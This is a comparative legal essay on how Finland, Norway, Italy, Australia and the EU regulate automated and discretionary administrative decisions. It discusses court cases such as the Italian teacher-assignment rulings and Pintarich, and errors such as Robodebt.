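Parliament approved the new rules on 23 February 2023, and they took effect on 1 May, according to Varma's *Automated decision-making*. Authorities had 18 months to make their existing systems comply. Varma, a Finnish pension insurer, uses automated decision-making for old-age pensions, among other things.

The new chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act applies when an authority closes a case by automatic data processing and no person reviews and approves the decision (Finlex's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023)). It therefore applies even if an official worked on a question earlier in the case, as long as nobody reviews and approves the final decision.

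The authority first has to study a type of case and identify the circumstances that would require individual consideration. Signs that a case requires it include the need for an overall assessment, a judgement about someone's personal situation, or extra information in the application that somebody has to interpret. People then write the rules for the remaining cases, so machine learning systems cannot decide them. Germany's ban on automated discretion does not restrict the technology in this way.

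Finland's restriction on discretion also differs from Germany's because it depends on whether the case contains anything that needs individual consideration, rather than on whether the provision gives the authority discretion. Two applications under the same provision can therefore be handled differently. For example, a woman who asks only for the standard sum and her rent can receive an automated decision, even though the law also covers other necessary costs, while her neighbour's claim for a kennel goes to an official.

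The authority has some freedom to decide which cases need individual consideration. Suppose Kela studied a hundred claims for kennels and found that its officials always paid up to €30 a night if the applicant lived alone and had been in hospital. It might conclude that such claims no longer need individual consideration and write a rule for them. The Finnish scholars Koivisto and Koulu, whose work Mäntylä and colleagues discuss, argue that deciding which cases are routine itself requires judgement, and that designers may not notice that a statutory term allows more than one answer.

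The companion rules in chapter 6a of Finland's Act on Information Management in Public Administration address this partly through documentation. The authority must record the program's rules clearly and completely enough to prove that they are lawful, and show how it has ensured that they do not discriminate unlawfully. It must also test the system and monitor the quality of its decisions. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* describes how one agency makes a separate decision to introduce automation for each type of case and explains the grounds and the applicable laws.

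The authority must also name the people who carry out each task, such as preparing the rules or checking the results. If a rule wrongly excludes all kennel costs, there should be a record of who wrote it and who was supposed to test it. Many of the people who develop and maintain public information systems are not civil servants, so the Act makes public-sector employees who do this work criminally liable in a similar way to civil servants.

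This is a clear improvement on the process owner, but it does not fully answer the constitutional objection. Officials are responsible for building and supervising the system, but none of them answers for an individual refusal as a caseworker would. Someone who wrote a rule carefully may not be to blame when it leads to a bad decision. Mäntylä and colleagues also consider the liability rules quite general, because each authority still decides how to divide the tasks.

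The affected person has two further safeguards. The authority must tell her that it decided the case automatically. She must also be able to request a free administrative review, which a person has to decide. Tax law allows some exceptions. A bill before Eduskunta proposed letting the Tax Administration decide certain review requests automatically, but only where the general conditions for automation are met. The exception is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a review, because the second program may lack the same fact as the first.

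### Dividing a decision between an official and a system

Under chapter 8b, the dog owner's case can be partly automated. An official assesses the facts that need individual consideration and leaves the rest to the system. The official reads her explanation, may phone her, and enters €240 as an accepted cost. The system adds this to the €800, writes the decision and pays her €1,040. If the official accepts only five nights, the system pays €950 and sends her the official's reasons with instructions for requesting a review.

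The Finnish Immigration Service's *Automated decision* describes a similar mixture. Specialists may handle some steps of the processing while others are automated. In certain cases, an applicant for a first residence permit for studies or an extended permit for a researcher may receive an automated decision.

Dividing the work this way saves more time than having an official approve every finished decision. It also guards better against automation bias, because the system cannot continue until somebody has assessed the kennel cost.

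However, this division of work works well only if the difficult part can be separated from the rest. Suppose the system also recovers an earlier overpayment by deducting €700 from the dog owner's assistance. The official has assessed the kennel bill correctly and the system has calculated the debt correctly, but the dog owner receives only €340, which does not cover her rent. If the law requires the recovery to be proportionate, somebody has to consider the amount she is left with. An authority could give the official that task too, but the system may then do little more than calculate the amounts and print the decision.

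Language models may still help the official. Mäntylä and colleagues cite the Finnish legal scholar Markku Suksi, who considers machine learning permissible in supporting tasks. A model might summarise the hospital's letter and highlight that the woman lives alone. If it also recommends amounts and the official always accepts them, the human assessment the statute requires becomes a formality.

### Norway's answer in the 2025 act

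Norway adopted a new Public Administration Act in June 2025, which takes effect in 2027 (Pedersen (2026), in *Ny forvaltningslov*). Section 11 first gives authorities a permission almost as broad as Sweden's. They may automate their procedure, including the decision, as long as they meet the other requirements for handling cases. Under the next paragraph, they may not automate a decision if its legal basis precludes this (Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 119 (2024–2025)* (2025)).

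The act therefore has no general ban on automated discretion. Whether a program may assess the kennel bill depends on how one interprets the provision on necessary costs. If that provision requires an assessment of the applicant's whole situation, it will probably exclude full automation with today's expert systems. A provision that lets an authority extend a deadline "where reasonable" may allow full automation if there is settled practice on what is reasonable.

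Sivilombudet's *Høringsinnspill* (2025), a submission by the Norwegian parliamentary ombudsman, explains why the Ministry of Justice did not set a firmer limit. Several Norwegian statutes for particular fields allow a program to apply discretionary conditions only if the outcome is "not in doubt". The ministry found it hard to define when an outcome is not in doubt, and thought this had to depend on each provision. The ombudsman broadly agrees, but wants regulations with examples. The ombudsman thinks discretion within clear limits can often be automated, but that designers can hardly foresee everything that might matter to a general assessment of reasonableness.

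The Norwegian Bar Association would go further and put the "not in doubt" test in the regulations, with examples of how to apply it, although it accepts that no separate rule is legally necessary (Advokatforeningen, *Innspill*, 2025). The test fits the dog owner's application quite well, since the €800 is not in doubt and the €240 is. But it is harder to build into software than it looks, because a program that has no field for the kennel bill will not flag a refusal to pay it as doubtful.

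The ministry also pointed out that if the rules an authority makes while building a system amount in substance to regulations, the authority needs the power to issue regulations and has to follow the procedure for adopting them. A rule that pays every hospital patient up to €30 a night for a kennel might be an example. In Finland the authority could treat such a rule as the result of its advance study of typical cases, but in Norway it might first have to consult the public. Consultation would take longer, but dog owners and animal shelters could point out cases that the designers had missed.

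Norway's general permission is also not enough on its own for decisions about individuals that fall under the European Union's data protection rule on solely automated decisions, as most refusals of social assistance would. The authority then needs a special legal basis, which can come from regulations under the new act for particular fields or from a statute. In the 2025–2026 session, the government proposed a clear legal basis for automated decisions on housing benefit (Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kommunal- og forvaltningskomiteen om Endringar i bustøttelova*).

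For those decisions, section 12 gives the person a right to an explanation and to a manual check, which the authority has to mention when it notifies her of the decision. The ministry believes the check must be able to lead to a different decision. Sivilombudet wants the time limit for an appeal to pause during the check, because otherwise the dog owner could miss it while waiting for the authority to look at her kennel bill.

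Under section 13, the authority must document the legal content of its system and normally publish it. The act does not prohibit machine learning, but this duty may restrict it considerably. The ombudsman, Sivilombudet, doubts that an authority can describe the legal content of a system whose decisive factors may vary between decisions and may change when the authority retrains it. It therefore suggests a right to an explanation of every decision, including when a system only recommends an outcome to an official. In one Norwegian case, a system at Nav, the welfare agency, gave weight to the doctor's age when predicting how long a patient's sick leave would last.

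Another error at Nav did not involve discretion. A fully automated system reduced disability benefit when recipients had other income, but the public register that supplied the figures did not distinguish well enough between income that should count and income that should not. As a result, certain decisions were always wrong. The German ban would not have prevented this if the calculation was a bound decision. Under the Finnish rules, the error would have been found only if someone had compared the register with what the benefit law required.

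## Italy: the algorithm that assigned teachers to schools

Italian courts developed their rules on automated discretion in disputes over a procedure for assigning teachers that was not supposed to involve discretion. In 2015 parliament authorised the education ministry to hire teachers on permanent contracts under an extraordinary national plan, and the ministry used a computer program to match them to posts. Applicants ranked all of Italy's provinces. Those qualified to support pupils with special needs also stated whether they preferred a support post or an ordinary one. The law required the ministry to go through each applicant's provinces in order of preference and, within each province, to go through the types of post in the same way.

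Phase B of the plan filled vacancies left after ordinary hiring, and phase C filled additional posts for extra teaching and short-term cover. A group of upper secondary teachers received phase B offers in September 2015 and later sued. According to *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent. n. 2270* (2019), a judgment of the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, they complained of being given posts in lower secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in provinces far from home. A few weeks after those offers, phase C gave lower-ranked teachers permanent posts in their own subjects and home provinces.

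The order of the phases could have produced such results without any fault in the code. Suppose Anna has 80 points, Carla has 60, and both want to work in Bari. In phase B the only vacancy is in Milan, so Anna gets it. Phase C then opens a post in Bari, which goes to Carla because Anna already has a job. Each phase follows the ranking, but over the two phases Carla gets the post they both wanted despite having fewer points. The court treated the two phases as a single procedure because teachers had made one application for both. It thought the results appeared to breach the statutory order of preferences, but it could not tell how the program had reached them.

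The teachers lost at first instance in December 2016. In August 2017 the Consiglio di Stato granted interim relief and ordered the ministry to look again for suitable local posts without relying on the computer's output. By the 2018/19 school year, three years after the original offers, the teachers were working in upper secondary schools. Their postings could be reversed, but they could not get back the years they had spent in the wrong job.

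A second group of disputes concerned a national transfer procedure in 2016. Teachers hired in phase C complained that the program had sent them to more distant provinces even though the provinces they had chosen had free posts. In September 2016 the ministry refused to disclose the algorithm behind the transfers between provinces. In the case challenging that refusal, published in *Diritto di accesso all'algoritmo, TAR Lazio apre nuovi scenari*, the regional administrative court for Lazio upheld the right of access in 2017. A year later the same court still described the algorithm as unknown.

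### The Lazio court's refusal

In 2018 the Lazio court held that the transfers were unlawful because no real administrative activity had taken place. It repeated the argument on 27 May 2019 in judgment 6606/2019, reprinted in La Nuova Procedura Civile's *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019). The court reasoned that an authority may not hand a procedure over to an impersonal mechanism that cannot assess individual cases, however large or complicated the procedure is. In its view, even an algorithm that takes account of people's circumstances, qualifications and scores can never secure the guarantees of the 1990 law on administrative procedure. The court also objected that, without reasons, neither the teacher nor a judge could follow the decision's logic, which weakened the constitutional right to go to court.

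This goes further than the German ban, because it would prevent a program from deciding even a child benefit claim that depends on two register entries. It also fits the teachers' case rather badly, because an official has little to assess individually if the law says that posts go to applicants by rank and stated preference. The objection about reasons is much stronger. A teacher posted 800 kilometres from home needs to know which of her preferences were not met and who got those posts instead, even if the ministry had no choice about the result.

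### Permission for serial decisions

The Consiglio di Stato had already taken a different view before the May judgment. In judgment 2270/2019, of 8 April, it encouraged authorities to let software take the final decision in serial or standardised procedures that process large numbers of applications, use objectively verifiable data and involve no discretion. Automation saves time and removes the risk that an official will be careless or dishonest. The court even regarded excluding human intervention from such sorting as a proper way to meet the constitutional duty of good administration.

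The court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. People make the rule, so it must be public, reasonable and proportionate like any other, and the software may not have any discretion in applying it. The authority must exercise its discretion when it designs the program, which must provide a reasonable solution for every possible case, even the most improbable.

No designer can meet that last requirement if it is taken literally. A program can apply a default, such as rejecting the application, to every case its designers did not foresee, but that default will sometimes be unreasonable. The German candle maker who missed a Christmas market because of cancer treatment would get a definite but wrong answer. The requirement works much better for the teachers' posts, where the law had settled most questions in advance. Even there, somebody had to decide what should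 happen to a phase B teacher when a better post opened in phase C.

The Consiglio di Stato held that judges must be able to examine how the authority built the process, what data it entered, whether the data were valid and how it managed them. Pilving and Mikiver, by contrast, would not require judges to examine the source code. The court annulled the results because nobody could understand how the program had assigned the posts and because the outcomes looked irrational.

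### Permission for discretionary decisions

Eight months later, the court stopped limiting algorithms to "bound" decisions, which leave the authority no discretion. Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) concerned the 2016 transfers. The court saw no reason for the limit, in principle or in practice. It reasoned that both bound and discretionary decisions serve the public interest, and that even bound ones require the authority to establish facts and check them against the purpose of the law. Software may be simpler to use for bound decisions, but discretionary ones can benefit from it too, especially where the discretion is "technical".

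In Italian law, technical discretion means judgement based on expert knowledge, as opposed to a choice between competing interests. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, describe how the culture ministry set complex formulas that turn data about applicants for performing arts funding into shares of the fund. In 2016 the Consiglio di Stato accepted this as an exercise of technical discretion that courts can review only to a limited extent. The ministry's experts made the difficult choices when they wrote the formulas. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, sees this as a general trend in which authorities increasingly exercise discretion in advance, when they design an algorithm. She notes that it raises questions of legitimacy and democratic control. For example, a theatre director who could argue with a panel about her own production may have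 no say in how much weight the formula gives to ticket sales.

*I principi della legalità algoritmica* (Carloni 2020) divides the case law into a first phase, which treated discretion as a limit on algorithms, and a second, which replaced that limit with three principles. The change is less secure than this suggests, because the court described the assignment of teachers as a procedure based on objective criteria and so did not have to decide anything about discretion. It said only that discretionary decisions could benefit from algorithms "in the abstract". No program in the case had weighed competing interests, so the judges had no occasion to test whether a program could do so.

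### Three conditions

The court based its conditions largely on the European Union's data protection regulation. The first condition, knowability, means that people can find out that an authority uses an automated process and understand its logic. The authority must disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. It must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it. Software companies cannot invoke commercial secrecy, because they accept the required transparency when they supply a tool for exercising public power.

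This condition decided the case. The ministry had argued that the algorithm only put the ministry's directives into mathematical form. The court answered that an authority must show that an algorithm complies with the law, at least by explaining what instructions it gave and how the program worked. The teachers in judgment 2270/2019 had also shown individual breaches of the rules, but in judgment 8472/2019 the lack of transparency was enough on its own to make the method unlawful. An affected person therefore does not have to identify an error in a program that nobody has explained to her.

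Another condition forbids discrimination. The authority must correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects based on, for example, ethnic origin, religion, political opinion or health. This requires attention to the input data and cooperation from the people who train or instruct the system. In the teachers' case, however, the clearest unequal treatment came from a rule, so even a program without errors would have reproduced it. Support teachers had to stay in support posts for five years and received no exemption for the transfer plan, although other teachers were exempted from a comparable three-year restriction.

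Under the remaining condition, an authority may not rely on the algorithm alone for a decision that has legal effects on a person or significantly affects them. The decision-making process must include a human contribution that can check, confirm or reject the automated result. The Consiglio di Stato used the same formula in judgment 881/2020, quoted in Rossa (2026), *Note sul principio di non esclusività algoritmica*. Italian scholars also call this principle the "reserve of humanity".

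According to Rossa, an official must adopt the final decision, be free to depart from the program's result and take responsibility for what is issued. To do that, the official must be able to reconstruct how the program reached its result, which is manageable with an expert system but often not with machine learning. Rossa concludes that this condition can only work together with the other two, because an official cannot meaningfully confirm a result that nobody can explain.

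For the transfers, the official could usefully list every teacher who received a post that Anna preferred to her own, along with their points and any legal priority. If one of them ranked below Anna and had no priority, the official would have to find out why that teacher got the post. But giving Anna the post in Bari means moving Carla, who may then displace someone else, so the official cannot simply correct one line of the output. At three minutes for each of 10,000 transfers, checking would take 500 hours, or about three months for one full-time official. That is feasible for a national procedure, though three minutes would hardly be enough if the official had to weigh family circumstances as well as compare scores.

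### Whether the permission survives the condition

The court allowed authorities to use algorithms for discretionary decisions but not to let the algorithm decide alone, because a person must be able to reject every result. How much of a discretionary decision can be automated in practice depends on when that person has to take part, and judgment 8472/2019 supports two readings on this point.

On the stricter reading, an official must consider each case before the decision takes effect. The court placed the human contribution within the decision-making process and referred to the "human in the loop" model, in which the machine must interact with a person to produce its result. Rossa reads the principle this way, as a ban on fully automated decisions. *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (2026) similarly takes the case law to require that a human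 official always adopts the final measure. Italy would then be close to Germany on discretionary decisions, since an official may also confirm a program's proposal under the German ban. It would be stricter on bound decisions, which would need an official too.

Under the looser reading, somebody in the authority only has to be able to check the program and overturn its results. The court said that an identifiable office must always be responsible for the decision and able to verify it, and that people may set up or control the tool before, during or after its operation. It also repeated its praise for procedures that lead directly to a final decision, which makes little sense if an official must approve every such decision. Galetta and D'Ancona report that in October 2019 the court accepted the automatic marking of answer sheets in public competitions because the marking left no room for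 evaluation and protected candidates' anonymity. An official who could revise individual marks might weaken that protection.

Galetta and D'Ancona suggest that the principle can mean having an "algorithm manager", a person who can explain the system to those affected. This comes close to the looser reading. They argue that an official who can explain a result can reasonably confirm or reject it. The arrangement would be practical, but it faces the same objection as the Finnish "process owner", since the manager may never have seen an individual teacher's application.

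De Bellis (2026), in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, finds that some legal systems link the human contribution to the right to an administrative review, which an official would carry out after the decision. This could be adequate for a teacher if the review came before the school year began, but not for a logging permit.

Ferrari Zumbini proposes to replace the division between bound and discretionary decisions with one between human, automated and hybrid decisions. This fits the Italian position quite well, since the court's permission to automate discretionary decisions is most convincing for hybrid ones, which involve both an official and a program. But to choose among the three, an authority still has to ask how much judgement the case requires. The most sensible way to reconcile the court's statements would be to require an official's involvement in every discretionary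 case and accept the looser form of control for serial, bound ones. The court has not drawn this line, either in its formula on human contribution or elsewhere.

### From the judgments to the statute book

The principles first entered legislation in public procurement. Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code requires contracting authorities to automate their activities where possible, including with AI, and repeats the three conditions almost word for word. Authorities must also publish a list of the technological solutions they use. Another article extends automated procedures to the evaluation of tenders, where the type of award allows it. Galetta and D'Ancona conclude that the code does not exclude AI from discretionary activity.

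Suppose a town wants a caterer for its schools and awards 30 points for price and 70 for quality. The lowest bid gets the full 30, and the others get proportionally fewer. If the lowest is €4 per meal, a bidder who asks €5 gets 30 × 4/5 = 24, a calculation that requires no judgment. A language model might also propose marks for the menus, but Article 30 requires a person who can reject them. If the official doesn't know why the model gave a bidder 61 for quality rather than 55, her approval adds very little.

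Law 132/2025, Italy's general law on artificial intelligence, extended the principle to the rest of public administration in September 2025. Under Article 14, authorities should use AI to work faster and improve their services, while ensuring that people can know how it works and trace its use. AI may only support the person who decides, who must remain autonomous and is solely responsible for the decision. Authorities must also train their staff and take technical and organisational measures to ensure that AI is used responsibly.

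For AI, this wording clearly favours the stricter reading, and it applies equally to bound and discretionary decisions. An Italian authority may therefore let a language model draft a demolition order but not issue one. The rule on sole responsibility could be harsh on officials who must handle hundreds of drafts a day, but it gives them a good reason to read the drafts if their managers allow enough time.

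The law may not cover the kind of program that started the litigation. It adopts the EU definition of an AI system, which applies to systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. In judgment 7891/2021, which Rossa discusses, the Consiglio di Stato had likewise distinguished AI, which learns from data, from traditional algorithms. If the ministry was right that its program only carried out written directives, the program was probably not AI in this sense. Italy's general law on administrative procedure does not define automated decisions or set conditions for them, so the rules for ordinary expert systems still come mainly from the judgments of 2019 and 2020, which are unclear about when an official must take part.

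The courts continued to apply those judgments in 2025. Rossa places the Consiglio di Stato's judgment 4929/2025 in the same line of cases. Botti, in *I procedimenti algoritmici e il diritto di accesso agli atti*, uses that ruling to examine access to records, including when an authority fully automates the procedure. Access matters particularly then, because the applicant may have no official to ask.

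In October 2025 the regional administrative court for Lombardy applied the idea to a lawyer. He represented a pupil whose school had not let her move up to the next year, and he cited precedents on matters such as planning and building amnesties, which he admitted finding with AI tools. The court dismissed the claim, held that whoever signs a document is responsible for its content and must check what the AI produced, and sent its judgment to the bar association. Rossa sees the same reasoning behind the duty of officials. A judge can discover a false precedent by looking it up, but an official who receives a plausible recommendation about a teacher or a caterer may have nothing comparable to check it against.

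## Australia: whether a decision needs a human mind

In Australia the argument starts with whether a program's result counts as a decision if nobody has thought about it, whereas Italian judges asked what an official must do with the result. The leading Australian case, the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), arose from a letter that a tax officer sent without reading it.

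### The letter about the interest

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The statute gives the office considerable discretion. The office "may" waive interest if, among other grounds, it is satisfied that special circumstances make this fair and reasonable, or that waiving it is "otherwise appropriate".

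Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, discussed the request with Pintarich by telephone. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into one of hundreds of computer templates, and the system produced a letter that he did not see before it went out. In it, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including estimated interest, if paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid on the last day.

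In May 2015 the office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded about $344,600. A year later, after further requests, the office waived part of that amount. Pintarich argued that the December letter had already exercised the power to waive, so the office could not decide the matter again.

### The majority and Justice Kerr

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich that the letter naturally meant his payment would settle both the tax and the interest. But they ruled against him, holding that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay, but not about the interest. He thought he had no authority to waive so much because he believed an internal limit of $75,000 was binding.

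The majority took their test from an earlier refugee case and saw no reason not to apply it to tax. In that case, a tribunal member had plainly made up his mind, and the dispute was about whether his decision had become final. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought such cases would be rare.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He saw no difference between using the template and signing a dictated letter without checking it when it had come back with a mistake. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare. Government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, with people involved only on review, and he thought the legal concept of a decision had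 to take account of that.

Kerr's test is fairer to the person who receives the letter, since she can read it but cannot know what an officer was thinking. Under his test, however, a faulty template might waive interest for 10,000 taxpayers at once. Kerr's partial answer was that an authority can sometimes treat a decision as invalid because of a serious legal error and make it again, but the tax office had chosen not to argue this against Pintarich.

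On appeal, Pintarich also argued that the letter bound the office as a contract or as a promise he had relied on. All three judges refused to consider these arguments because he had not raised them at trial, when the office could have brought evidence against them. The court therefore did not decide whether someone in his position could win on either argument.

### Automated discretion without a statute

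In *Pintarich*, an officer started the process and intended to send a letter, so the case did not concern full automation. The majority also described their test as a general statement that may not suit every issue. The case still creates a difficulty for an authority that automates a discretionary decision without permission from parliament.

Suppose the tax office uses a program to answer requests to waive interest, and no statute authorises this. The program refuses Helen's request and grants Tom's. No official has reached a conclusion about either request, so on the majority's test the office has decided neither. If Helen finds this out, she may benefit, because she can argue that the office still has to consider her request. Tom cannot safely rely on the letter granting his, and the office could ask him for the interest a year later.

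It is less clear whether Helen could ask a court to review the refusal itself. Huggins (2021) argues in *Addressing Disconnection* that the gap between the legal meaning of a decision and the way agencies now work limits judicial review. The majority in *Pintarich* found that the case law about which decisions courts can review gave little help with their own question, so a later court could reasonably use a wider meaning of "decision" for review. The Estonian Supreme Court avoided the problem by treating an automated decision as an ordinary administrative act, which exists even if it is unlawful.

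The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal bills, takes the cautious view in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The note also applies the term "automated decision making" to programs that match data, summarise a file or recommend an outcome to an official, but it does not state the same requirement for them.

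### Provisions that attribute the decision to an official

Parliament usually deals with this by letting a minister or senior official arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and by treating the program's decisions as that person's own. This legal fiction provides the decision-maker who was missing in *Pintarich*. According to OPC, the person must be identifiable by position or title and bear ultimate responsibility. The person will usually be the minister, the secretary of the department or the head of the agency.

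The arrangement resembles the managerial responsibility that Finland's Constitutional Law Committee rejected as artificial, but it at least gives Helen a decision to challenge and somebody to bring the challenge against.

Most of the provisions make no exception for discretion. Section 495A of the Migration Act, which dates from 2001, covers any purpose for which the minister "may, or must" make a decision or exercise a power under designated parts of migration law. In Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), the immigration department relied on this wording when a senator asked what authority it had to let a program issue invitations under its skilled migration scheme. Section 101B of the National Health Act 1953 covers administrative action that the minister or secretary "may or must" take. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which the law firm HWL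 Ebsworth quotes in *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), covers any purpose for which the secretary may make decisions under social security law.

Read literally, "may" brings discretionary powers within all three provisions. The provisions could also be read more narrowly, as parliament authorising the use of programs only for what a program can lawfully do. On that reading, a person might still have to exercise a power to respond to "special circumstances", even though the section does not exclude that power.

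Two bills from 2026 would expressly settle the question, in opposite directions. Barlow reports in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* that a bill on the national disability insurance scheme would allow programs to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements and form "states of mind". The provision on states of mind addresses a real difficulty, because the tax statute requires the decision-maker to be "satisfied" of certain things, and attributing a program's decision to an official may leave it unclear whether anybody was satisfied. The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the other bill on 7 September. It would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgements, with exceptions that could matter a great deal, according to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards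 and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

Agencies may automate less than the statute allows. The immigration department told The Koala News (*Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*) that its computers can grant student visas, but that an officer makes every decision to refuse one. This division is sensible when only the applicant is likely to suffer from a mistake. It would not have protected the birds at Päraküla, where the harmful decisions were grants.

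### The rule against fettering

Even a program with a statutory basis is subject to an older common-law rule against fettering discretion. If parliament gives an authority a choice, the authority must not bind itself in advance to a fixed rule. It may adopt a policy and follow it in ordinary cases, as German authorities do with their guidelines, but it must remain willing to depart from the policy when a case calls for it.

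The tax office's policy on payment arrangements, which the court reproduced in *Pintarich*, shows how an authority can stay within the rule. The policy lists factors such as the taxpayer's financial position and record of paying on time, and introduces them with the words "Without limiting the Commissioner's discretion in relation to a particular case". A programmer can turn each factor into a question with a score. The introductory words are much harder to code because they refer to whatever the list leaves out.

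Suppose the program waives interest on payments up to 60 days late if the taxpayer uploads a medical certificate in her own name. Helen paid 90 days late because she was nursing her dying brother. If an officer refused her only because of the 60-day limit, she could argue that the officer had treated a guideline as law. The program treats the guideline as law for everybody who falls outside it. People can make the same mistake, as Celantano did with his $75,000 limit, but a colleague could have corrected him before he turned to the next file.

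Senate committees that examine legislation have also raised objections to automating discretionary decisions. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports that one committee warned of programs "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria" to decisions that depend on the merits of each case. It asked then home affairs minister Clare O'Neil to assure it that a planned tool would not fully automate discretionary decisions. OPC now tells departments to expect this scrutiny and to consult the Attorney-General's Department before requesting a provision on automated discretion.

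A provision like section 495A establishes who made the decision, but that person may still have fettered the discretion. Parliament probably authorised a tool without changing the standard for a lawful decision. OPC supports this view by requiring automated systems to meet the ordinary principles of legality, fairness, rationality and transparency. One could argue instead that parliament accepts fixed rules when it authorises a program to exercise a discretionary power, since a program in 2001 could hardly have worked any other way. A language model might avoid the fettering objection more easily than an expert system, because it could take the dying brother into account without a rule about brothers. The authority would then have to show that the model had done so.

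### The advice of 2004

*Computer says no* (Hogan-Doran, 2017) describes a 2004 report by the Administrative Review Council, a body that advised the federal government on administrative law. The report examined which decisions suit automation and how agencies can avoid or correct errors, and it set out 27 principles of best practice. The Council advised that expert systems should not automate the exercise of discretion, but that they were generally suitable for decisions that involved no discretion and could help officials with those that did. CIO's *Government review finds humans better experts than software* adds that the Council found the software useful but wanted people to keep control of decisions and responsibility for them.

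According to Huggins, the report also identified the limits of a discretionary power as a likely source of error when programmers translate a statute into code. She says the constitution makes such errors harder to prevent, because Australian courts may interpret a statute only when there is an actual dispute about somebody's rights or duties. An agency therefore cannot ask a judge whether its draft program applies the law correctly, and the first authoritative answer may come after the program has decided thousands of cases.

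The Council's advice did not bind parliament, which had passed section 495A three years earlier. A later government abolished the Council, but the federal Ombudsman still publishes a guide that contains the Council's principles.

### Robodebt and the unfinished reform

The pressure for a general law came from Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and often assumed it was earned evenly across the year, although benefits depended on actual earnings in each fortnight. A student who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits only in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and so to owe money. The scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as debtors, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), on Kate Chaney's website.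 A royal commission found it unlawful in July 2023. The fault lay in the calculation, as in the Norwegian disability benefit case, and an official who averaged incomes by hand would have produced the same unlawful debts, though fewer of them. Robodebt is strong evidence of how far one wrong rule can spread when no one checks individual cases, but it shows little about how well a program would exercise discretion.

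The commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government set aside more than $10 million for this and for bringing back the Administrative Review Council, as Brookes reported in *Robodebt ruins*. A public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarised the results in August 2025.

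Progress since then has been slow. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework for federal agencies, one of five AI safety priorities that iTnews described in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September her department was still consulting, and the government was unlikely to support Chaney's bill. The bill would limit automated discretion and require risk assessments, explanations for the people affected, a public register of systems, and a way for a person to override high-risk systems.

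The need for an override had already come up in care for older people. Under the aged care law in force since November 2025, an assessor may spend three hours with someone who has complex needs, after which an algorithm classifies the person for home support. An official confirmed to a parliamentary committee that the assessor's side is not allowed to override the classification, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor forms a view of the individual case, but the law gives that view no effect on the classification, so it is of little use to the applicant.

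The industry body Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. In mid-2026 the Senate voted to let assessors overturn a classification that understates a person's needs (Aged Care Insite, *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*). The governing Labor party opposed the bill, but the minister, Sam Rae, promised human oversight of contested results (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney objects that the government's remedy covers only results that are "clearly incorrect", and only in aged care. A classification that is harsh but not clearly wrong might not qualify, though an assessor's discretion would matter most in such difficult cases.

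## European Union rules and Austria's scoring of job seekers

Australia's aged care assessors meet the applicant but may not change the program's classification. Austria's employment service, by contrast, planned to let counsellors overrule a program's estimate of a job seeker's chances of finding work. Austria's data protection authority banned the system before the service could introduce it nationwide. A five-year lawsuit followed over how much an official has to contribute to a decision before it no longer counts as automated.

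The dispute arose under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and governs the use of information about identifiable people.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* sets out Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Public authorities normally need the exception for national law because someone applying for housing benefit, for example, is not concluding a contract, and their consent means little if they need the money.

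In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the EU Court treated this right as a general ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to contest the decision, but only under the exceptions for contracts and consent. The Court held that a national law allowing automated decisions must provide at least these three safeguards, along with measures against errors and discrimination.

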